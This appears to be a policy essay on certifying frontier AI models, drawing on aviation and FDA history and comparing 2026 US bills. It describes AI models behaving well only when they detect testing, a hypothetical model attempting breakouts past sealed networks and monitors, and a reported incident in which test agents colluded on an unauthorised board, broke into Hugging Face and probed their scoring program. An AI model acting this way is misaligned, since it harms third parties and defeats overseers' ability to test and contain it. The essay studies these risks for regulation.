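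The formula also requires the trials to resemble real use. If Heron detects that it is being tested in nine trials out of ten and behaves well in those, 3,000 clean trials contain only 300 useful ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Attackers are another problem, because they look for the rare input that works and then repeat it. Once someone posts a successful jailbreak online, Heron's failure rate in random trials is a poor guide to how often it will fail in use.

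### Why aviation can promise one in a billion

For airliners, regulators expect any failure that would be catastrophic to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, proving this through flight alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system expected to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

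Butler and Finelli then considered two shortcuts. Engineers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement. But for six experimental programs, finding the last fault that mattered would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing. Alternatively, several teams can write separate versions of a program, so that a fault in one version can be offset by the others. This multiplies the reliability only if the versions fail independently, and they concluded that no practical experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates. Littlewood likewise found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

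Regulators therefore also need evidence about how engineers designed and built the system. For flight software, they expect a manufacturer to trace the program back to written requirements and to review and test each part. NASA recommended also proving mathematically that critical software meets its specification. Such evidence can still fail, as it did when Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds, but it lets examiners check more than the number of successful flights.

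Heron's weights offer almost no design evidence, because no engineer chose them or can explain what each one is for. Engineers did design the systems around the model, such as its network connections, the permissions it needs before acting and the switch that turns it off. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, advises engineers to build critical systems so that their reliability depends on few interacting parts. Aldgate could follow this advice by running Heron on a network with no outgoing connection. An examiner could confirm that the connection is absent much more easily than they could check the model's intentions.

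AI also does not have to meet aviation's target in every use. If 3,000 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000, 100 supervised uses a day would produce at most one failure every ten days on average. A hospital with staff ready to intervene might accept that. The body could therefore certify a model for limited use on evidence too weak to justify wider use.

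### Would approval regulation come too early?

Supporters and critics of approval regulation largely agree that the tests are weak, but they disagree about whether a regulator should have the power to refuse approval before the tests improve.

*Certified Safe* (2024) supports such a power and models its process on the FAA's. A developer would need permission before training, and would then agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. But the paper calls the difficulty of demonstrating safety perhaps the most troubling obstacle. Because the risks are new, a regulator may not be able to write a complete list. On this point the paper cites *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, which covers the pitfalls of approval regulation. Even with a complete list, developers would struggle to design experiments that prove each requirement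 is met.

The AI Now Institute (2024) considers certification better suited to products built on a model, such as a tool for diagnosing patients, than to the model itself, because a regulator can assess a product against its purpose. Predicting every harm the underlying model could cause may be intractable, and the institute suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a more useful guide there.

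The objection about lists has weakened since 2024. OpenAI's own proposal named the main catastrophic risks in 2026, and a certifier could start with those instead of every possible harm. The objection about experiments has grown stronger, as METR's three estimates for Sol show how hard it is to measure even a familiar ability. Regulating applications, as AI Now prefers, has also become harder, because a model that can use computers and the internet can do damage before anyone builds a specialised product with it.

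The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is more optimistic in *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws partly on interviews with 20 experts. The institute compares large AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It concedes that the pathways to harm are much less well understood for AI, but argues that the FDA learned how to regulate largely by reviewing applications and that an AI regulator could do the same. The regulator would at first set light requirements for approval and strong ones for disclosure, then add fixed pass marks once experts agreed on tests. Developers would have to prove safety from the start, and the threat of refusal would give them a reason to hand over evidence.

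Some of that learning has come from CAISI's voluntary tests and METR's access to Sol's raw reasoning, without any threat to refuse approval. But developers would find it harder to deny access to a regulator that could refuse to approve their models.

China's mandatory test is less encouraging because it mostly covers what chatbots tell the public. When companies must pass a test, they produce evidence about whatever the regulator asks about, which may not be the most serious danger.

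ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports the institute's later finding that evaluations cannot establish safety alone and need to be combined with other forms of governance. This is compatible with an approval gate, provided that passing the tests is only one of the conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar sequence, in which companies first share their test results and regulators later gain a say over release. If regulators wait for better tests, the later stage may never come, since nobody has to declare the tests ready.

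### Did the FDA's power create the science?

In 1937, a chemist at the American company S.E. Massengill dissolved a drug for throat infections in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died. An American Medical Association laboratory identified the poison soon after the first reports. The science needed to prevent the disaster therefore already existed, but no law required Massengill to use it.

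In 1938, after rejecting stronger drug laws for years, Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But the FDA had only 60 days to object, and companies did not have to show that a drug worked.

That weak power still prevented a much larger disaster. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, repeatedly found it incomplete, and each time the 60 days restarted. She was worried about nerve damage and did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects. Doctors abroad discovered this in late 1961, while she was still waiting for better evidence. Her refusals had kept the drug off the American market for more than a year.

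The scandal led Congress to add the "substantial evidence" standard for effectiveness in 1962. Researchers had already developed the necessary methods. British doctors had published a famous randomised trial of a tuberculosis drug in 1948, and American researchers had run a very large trial of the polio vaccine in 1954. But few drug companies ran such trials until the law made sales depend on them. The FDA did not set out in detail what counted as a well-controlled study until 1970, eight years after it gained the power to require one.

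The FDA also had to re-examine the drugs it had approved since 1938. Panels from the National Academy of Sciences began reviewing them in 1966. By 1984, the FDA had acted on more than 3,400 products and found that nearly a third did not work for their stated purpose, though patients had been taking them for decades.

So the power to refuse mostly came after the basic science, then spread it through the industry and made it more exact. An AI certifier could do the same for tests that researchers already know how to run, such as repeated breakout trials. It is less likely to solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, because no laboratory has a reliable method for companies to adopt. The chemists of 1937 did not have to worry that testing would change the result, because diethylene glycol is as poisonous in a laboratory as in a pharmacy.

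### A release check would have missed Hugging Face

Thalidomide harmed some Americans even though the FDA never approved it. The company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors in the name of research, and *Certified Safe* cites an FDA count of 17 abnormal births. Congress therefore also gave the FDA more control over drug trials.

Testing an AI model can also cause harm before its release. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the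 test's scoring program worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers. No customer had asked the agents to do anything, so a check on what customers may use would not have covered them. Such a check also would not cover a model that Aldgate uses only to write its own code.

The incident also shows that a certifier could cause an accident. If examiners ask Heron to attack a network, they must first know that the network is sealed. The statute should therefore require approval of the test site before the most dangerous evaluations, whether Aldgate or the certifier runs them.

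OpenAI later used the incident to build a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. The test is useful, but these are the company's own figures, and a result of 0% in 100 trials would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%. A developer can also train a model to avoid one known mistake without making it trustworthy in other settings.

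### Five ways to act on weak evidence

A legislature can respond to these limits in at least five ways, several of which it could combine.

| Option | What the certifier would find | If the tests are inconclusive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding approval now | Heron meets a full safety standard | Heron stays off the market | Nobody can yet write or test the full standard |
| Provisional approval | Heron is acceptable for named uses until a set date | The certifier narrows the permission or refuses it | Customers come to depend on Heron |
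| Safety case | Aldgate's argument for a stated use is sound | Aldgate must repair the argument | Reviewers may miss what it leaves out |
| Certifying the developer | Aldgate can test, contain and monitor its models | Aldgate must improve its practices | A well-run company can build a dangerous model |
| Monitoring with power to suspend | Nothing before release | Heron goes on sale | Too late for sudden harm or published weights |

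**Making approval binding now** gives the certifier the most power and the least guidance. The Cato Institute calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed for a technology that changes this fast. That criticism applies most strongly to a law that requires proof of general safety, and less to one that starts with a few measurable requirements, such as the 1% limit, and lets the certifier add others as tests improve. Each addition would resemble an FAA special condition.

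**Provisional approval** lets the certifier collect better evidence while exposing few people to the model. Suppose Heron has passed 3,000 trials, and the certifier allows hospitals 1,000 supervised uses a day for 90 days. If no failure occurs, Heron will have completed 93,000 trials and uses without one, and its highest plausible failure rate will fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 31,000. The calculation holds only if the supervisors would notice a failure and if later uses resemble these.

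An expiry date also requires Aldgate to justify an extension, whereas the FDA had to fight for years to remove Makena, a drug with accelerated approval. But if 500 hospitals rely on Heron by the ninetieth day, officials will find it hard to let the permission lapse. The certifier could reduce this pressure by requiring each hospital to keep a working alternative.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Aldgate might argue that Heron tries to break out in at most 1 in 1,000 uses, that its sealed network stops 99% of attempts, and that monitors catch 90% of the rest. If these protections fail independently, at most one use in a million ends in an undetected breakout. With 10 million uses a day, Heron would make at most 10,000 attempts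 daily, of which at most ten would succeed undetected.

The weak step is the assumption of independence, which Butler and Finelli also questioned for flight software. A model skilled enough to defeat the network may be skilled enough to defeat the monitors. If every attempt that escapes the network also escapes detection, the number that escape both rises from ten a day to 100. A safety case helps because it states the assumption openly, so a reviewer can demand a test of the monitors against the same attacks that defeated the network.

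Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe. An AI certifier should therefore employ people whose job is to argue against the developer's safety case.

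**Certifying the developer** would cover training, testing and internal use, which a certificate for one released model misses. METR was reassured about Sol because OpenAI had avoided training the model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning, had monitored its use inside the company and had shared incidents with METR. A certifier could check all three practices today, even though it cannot measure loss of control. The certificate should state that it covers Aldgate's practices and does not certify that Heron is safe.

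**Monitoring with power to suspend** doesn't delay releases, and it catches problems that no test anticipated. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) notes that regulators in other fields combine tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and sometimes use the incidents they find to improve the tests. If monitoring is the only safeguard, it relies on someone noticing harm in time, and OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

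When a model runs on its developer's servers, the evidence best supports certifying the developer before dangerous tests begin, then approving limited uses of each model for a fixed period, with monitoring throughout. Aldgate could use a safety case to justify each extension. Letting an approval expire or suspending it cannot withdraw weights that are already published, so publishing weights would still need stronger evidence at the start.

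### Is a weak certificate worse than none?

The case against certifying early is that an official seal can make people careless. Suppose certification halves the risk of each use of Heron, but hospitals trust the seal and use Heron without supervision three times as often. Total harm then rises by 50%. Aldgate would advertise the certificate, and officials who had signed it would be reluctant to admit a mistake. The ineffective drugs that stayed on sale after 1938 show that such errors can last for decades.

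A certifier can partly address this by printing the limits on the certificate, including what it did not test. But Astra's 99.9% suggests that readers will remember the number and forget the qualification. Binding limits would be better protection. If the certificate covers only supervised use in hospitals, Aldgate should be barred from selling Heron to a bank, and should not be able to use the certificate as a defence when victims sue.

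People also trust models that nobody has certified. OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model", and many customers have no better information. A narrow finding from an independent examiner would probably give them less false assurance than the company's own claim. The FDA's early record supports the same view. Under the same law that let through so many useless drugs, Kelsey was able to keep thalidomide off the market before anyone in the United States could prove it was dangerous.

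## How would the bills of 2026 build an American certifier?

The three serious bills in Congress would all put the certifier in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who would test a model and what would happen if it did badly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan announced a revised version without Obernolte in November. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff.

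The July column of the table follows the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The other columns draw on Hashim and colleagues and on public accounts of the sponsors' plans. A dash marks a point these descriptions do not settle.

| | FRONTIER, July text | FRONTIER, November revision | SAFE AI, discussion draft | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI | Commerce Department |
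| Head | Under Secretary for AI Security | – | – | – |
| Who appoints | Commerce Secretary | – | – | – |
| Senate confirmation | Not required | – | – | – |
| Term | None | – | – | – |
| Limits on dismissal | None | – | – | – |
| Who tests | IVOs, which the developer hires | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies | IVOs |
| Power to block a release | Only by emergency order | Yes, but details open | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary | Yes; no release without approval |
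| Emergency orders | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | – | Yes | – |
| Funding | A fee that covers registration only | – | – | – |
| Special hiring powers | None | – | – | – |
| Start | First rules due in 180 days; most company duties after a year or more | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | – |
| State laws | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incident reports | Keeps stricter ones | Keeps stricter ones | Keeps stricter ones |

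Most of the dashes concern the office itself. Public discussion of these bills has focused much more on what a regulator could do to a company than on who would lead the regulator, for how long and with what budget.

### A regulator created in a definition

The July FRONTIER Act creates its regulator in item 21 of its definitions, which defines the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security as an official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. No other clause sets up an office, fixes a term or limits the grounds for dismissal. The Senate has to confirm the existing Under Secretary in charge of export controls, but it would have no vote on this one. The Secretary could therefore fill the post within days, and dismiss the appointee as quickly as the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI.

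Within 180 days of enactment, she would have to issue rules on three subjects: minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, the licensing of IVOs, and which changes to a model or a plan are large enough to trigger new duties. The bill requires public comment on all of them. By Mark and Scher's count, that procedure usually takes longer than 180 days, so she would probably miss the deadline even with a full staff on the first day.

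Some duties would begin whether or not the rules existed. For example, a large developer such as Aldgate would have to publish a safety plan within a year. But the duty to hire an IVO would take effect a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity for a client. Any delay in licensing would delay that duty by the same amount, and the duty would never begin if she never licensed an IVO.

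The bill has no funding section. She could charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them, not the cost of writing rules, licensing IVOs or reading their reports. She would also have to recruit engineers without any special authority over pay. Congress could still fund her work in the yearly budget, as it does for CAISI, but she would have to ask for the money while her first deadlines were running.

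The limits on whom the Act covers are also awkward. The bill requires her to set the computing threshold where it captures the dangerous models, taking account of better algorithms and hardware, yet she could only raise it. If a rival matched Heron with half the computing power, the bill would require her to lower the threshold, which she would have no authority to do.

A developer would need an IVO only if it were "very large", meaning it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Like the June draft's revenue test, this test would miss a laboratory with rich investors and few sales.

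### The Secretary's emergency orders

The July bill gives its strongest power to the Commerce Secretary, who could order Aldgate to stop training, using or selling Heron. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need her agreement. By contrast, the law protects the technical official at the FAA, where the Transportation Secretary cannot overrule a certificate. The July bill also does not require the Under Secretary to put her advice in writing, so if she thought Heron was dangerous and the Secretary left it on sale, the public might never learn that they had disagreed.

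The order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain crimes without human oversight, or escaping control. Heron's 3% breakout rate would probably not be enough on its own. The Secretary would also have to explain what harm a breakout would foreseeably cause, and how soon.

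A provisional order takes effect when Aldgate receives it and lasts up to 45 days. Aldgate has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, has 30 days to decide. A court can lift the order before a final one replaces it only on constitutional grounds. Heron could therefore be off the market for more than six weeks before an independent judge looks at the evidence. The time limits are still an improvement on the NRC chairman's open-ended emergency orders. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

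Aldgate could not evade an order by retraining Heron slightly, because the order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on Heron's output. Defying it would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some uses of export controls like the order against Anthropic in June 2026. But an administration could give a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, and argue that the limit did not apply.

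### From the June draft to the November revision

The July bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. That draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis, a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, and special pay authority. DLA Piper traces these provisions to an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

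That is ten times what Congress now gives CAISI each year. At the FDA's average cost per employee in drug review, about $340,000, it would pay for roughly 290 people, which fits Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of examiners. But an authorization only permits Congress to spend the money, and a later budget law has to provide it.

The June draft planned a properly staffed office that would mainly test models and write voluntary guidelines. The July bill includes a power to stop models but no plan for the office. The bill's sponsors had split the draft into separate bills because the whole draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, so CAISI's funding and pay authority would have to come from another bill.

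The FRONTIER Act reached the House seven weeks after the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes this as fast for Congress. The bill shows signs of haste. For example, it numbers its definitions but later refers to them by letter.

The November revision proposed changing the most disputed part of the bill, which determines the state laws it would override. The June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. The July bill would have overridden a narrower set of state laws, with no time limit. The revision, as described in a summary Trahan published on 19 November, would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

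There is no public sign that the revision fixed the other gaps. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, and they describe no new provisions on the head's appointment, term or funding. Trahan could add most of these provisions in a page. Senate confirmation would be the hardest to agree on, because it could leave the post empty in the months when the first rules are due.

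### Who would test Heron?

If the limit on breakouts were 1%, Heron's rate of 3% would lead to quite different results under the three bills.

**Under the July FRONTIER text**, Aldgate would hire a licensed IVO, which would report to Aldgate and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The IVO must weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, a harder test than the separate yearly audit of whether Aldgate followed its own plan. Aldgate would have 14 days to explain what it will do about any weakness, and the IVO would have another week to say whether that is adequate. The bill penalizes failures to hire an IVO, open the records and file reports, but it does not clearly penalize a refusal to make the corrections, although the Under Secretary's rules might. Aldgate could release Heron unless the Secretary found that a catastrophe was imminent.

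**Under SAFE**, government evaluators working inside Aldgate would test Heron before the company used it internally or released it. Heron would have to meet a standard set by the government, and the Secretary could block it.

**Under MONITOR**, an IVO would examine Heron, and Aldgate would need the regulator's approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach.

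Khan points out that the argument for government evaluators is strongest while there are few laboratories. But in her comments on OpenAI's proposal, she also warns that a release gate is only as binding as the capacity of the office behind it allows. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost about $17 million a year at the FDA's average cost per person, more than CAISI's current funding. The evaluators might also come to share the views of the companies hosting them. The NRC faces this problem with the inspectors it stations at reactors, and it limits how long each one may stay at the same plant.

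Supporters of IVOs expect competition to keep standards up. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in a collection of supporters' statements published by Capitol Releases. Evidence from vehicle testing and factory audits suggests that competition lowers standards when clients choose their inspectors.

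The July text gives IVOs one serious incentive to be careful. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill also makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, so the victims of a careless IVO would get nothing from it. The bill bans yearly audit fees that depend on the audit's result, and it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later rules.

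MONITOR would put more pressure on an IVO than FRONTIER would. An unfavorable report would mostly embarrass Aldgate under FRONTIER, but under MONITOR it could keep Heron off the market and cost Aldgate billions. The final text of MONITOR should therefore set stricter rules on who chooses and pays the IVO.

SAFE also goes beyond testing single models. CAISI could make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and could require a specified level of human oversight. It might, for instance, require Aldgate to have engineers approve every change that Heron makes to its successor. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That would be a great deal of power for an office that lost two directors between April and July 2026, so the missing details about leadership matter more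 in SAFE than in the other bills.

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule against OpenAI after the July 2026 break-in. Khan considers liability the hardest part of OpenAI's own proposal to pin down, because the company states it as a single principle, even though liability is what would give the other duties consequences. Liability can work before better tests exist, but even a rich company could not pay for the worst disasters.

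### Eighteen months

Hashim and colleagues think SAFE's biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would not start until 18 months after enactment. The July FRONTIER text would hardly be faster. The table assumes that the President signs each bill on 1 March 2027, and that the Under Secretary meets her deadline exactly and licenses an IVO the same day.

| Date | FRONTIER, July text | SAFE |
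|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Emergency orders possible | Emergency orders possible at about this time |
| 28 August 2027 | Rules due; first IVO licensed | |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers' safety plans due | |
| 28 August 2028 | Last day for the largest developers to hire an IVO | |
| 1 September 2028 | | Most measures begin |
| February 2029 | First IVO reports due | |

Either way, several generations of models would appear before the first compulsory assessment. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra within months. If Congress had passed SAFE in October 2024, the evaluators would have started work 18 months later, in April 2026, just as Anthropic announced Mythos, the first model with such unusual hacking abilities.

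Some delay is unavoidable because the certifier has to hire people, write standards and take comments, and companies need to know the standards before they can meet them. But SAFE's evaluators could start learning how Aldgate trains and tests its models long before the standards were agreed. Without evaluators, the Secretary would spend the first 18 months with the power to halt models but little independent evidence about when to use it. Putting evaluators in place after three or six months, and leaving the binding standards until later, would solve much of this problem without rushing the rules.

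### Other bills and older ones

A 2024 Senate bill would have placed the certifier elsewhere, in a new AI Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department, but the bill expired when that Congress ended.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the job to the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their programme would start testing within 90 days and that developers would have to take part before releasing a model. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The department has experience with secrets, and its laboratories already work on nuclear weapons. But under the bill, testing would serve mainly to collect evidence for Congress. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend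 a permanent framework, and the programme would also develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization. The computing threshold could change only with Congress's approval, making it even more rigid than the FRONTIER Act's.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security power to order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the bill's Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, as saying it would prevent "catastrophic harm". Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to switch their models off. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day.

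Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced this bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it probably would not have covered the break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only models offered to third parties. The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Congress could easily fix this by covering any incident that reaches a computer outside the test.

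More radical proposals would regulate companies as well as models. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a charter authority that would decide whether a company may operate. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their bill would require developers of advanced AI to suspend work until the department had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will revive the bill in January, and notes that superintelligence would be hard to define in law. A department enforcing a ban would need an even better test of capability than a certifier would.

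### What Anthropic has asked for

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers would hire evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its thresholds for harm match FRONTIER's. Only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

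Requiring a judge's approval protects a company from a politically motivated shutdown, which Anthropic has reason to fear after what happened in June. It also delays the response when copies of Heron are attacking hospitals on a Friday night. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but the government's lawyers would first have to explain a technical danger to a judge who may never have seen one like it. Under FRONTIER, the order comes before the judge's review, which is usually better in an emergency.

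Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That seems right for the June episode, when a single department acted within a day. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, though weaker than FRONTIER. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that it is an early, private draft and would override some state laws.

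Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stronger outline. Common Dreams reports that the outline would include government authority to block unsafe models, independent evaluators with "employee-like access", and safety thresholds that a company must meet before developing its models further. Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Casar replied that slowing down is not enough.

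The outline is closer to SAFE than to Anthropic's October draft. Lawmakers could reasonably ask the company which of the two it would support in a committee vote, since a company can gain credit for a strict outline while its lobbyists work from a milder text.

### Objections and replies

**The bills could expose trade secrets.** NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that aggressive audits and data-sharing could put secrets and private records at risk. The July FRONTIER text partly addresses this concern. Developers could require the yearly auditors to work on their premises and could restrict note-taking. They could also redact what they publish. IVO reports held by the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. But officials could still obtain unredacted reports,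 and a store of information on five companies' weaknesses would attract spies. SAFE's evaluators might reduce that risk, because less material would have to leave the building.

A federal floor would leave a patchwork of state laws, because each state could still add to it. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter of the June draft, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that such a patchwork would make America fall behind China. But frontier developers are few and rich, and they can follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. A conflict in which one state requires what another forbids would be more serious, and Congress could override state laws in those cases only.

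The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed the June draft on the grounds that Washington should not stop states from protecting people. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said in an article carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its effect on state laws made it worse than nothing as written. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends the July bill, which generally leaves states free to regulate how people use AI.

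The July text supports the critics more than its narrower scope suggests. It would immediately stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" in the areas it covers, but the main federal duties would begin a year later. "New" could mean that existing state laws survive, but Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If the text does block those laws, companies could spend a year under neither set of rules. The November revision would largely remove this danger. However, it would leave courts to decide which state laws are more protective, which is difficult when, for example, a state requires more audits but demands less of the auditor.

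Hashim and colleagues complain that FRONTIER is too weak because it lacks binding standards. Its defenders can answer that nobody yet knows how to write a complete standard, and that licensing, incident reports and emergency orders would help in the meantime. That would justify a short standard, but not leaving standards out entirely.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans there. If President Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. That would take up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted for it.

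A veto is quite possible. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation in favour of voluntary commitments. Schiff replied that profit and competition make voluntary restraint hard to sustain, because a careful company risks falling behind. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Lieu, who will hold the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

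Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor. The kill switch has broader support. According to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026), Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that has the FRONTIER Act, backs it. Lieu wanted his bill passed before the present Congress ends. Saxena quotes another Democrat, Sam Liccardo, as saying that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits.

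Congress may therefore enact a power to shut models down and a duty to publish safety plans before it creates a certifier. Such a law would be useful after an accident, but nobody in government would have the staff or the right to examine Heron beforehand. In the same law, Congress could give CAISI a permanent budget and a right to test models. A later certifier would need both, and Congress could provide them without first agreeing on whether models should need approval before release.
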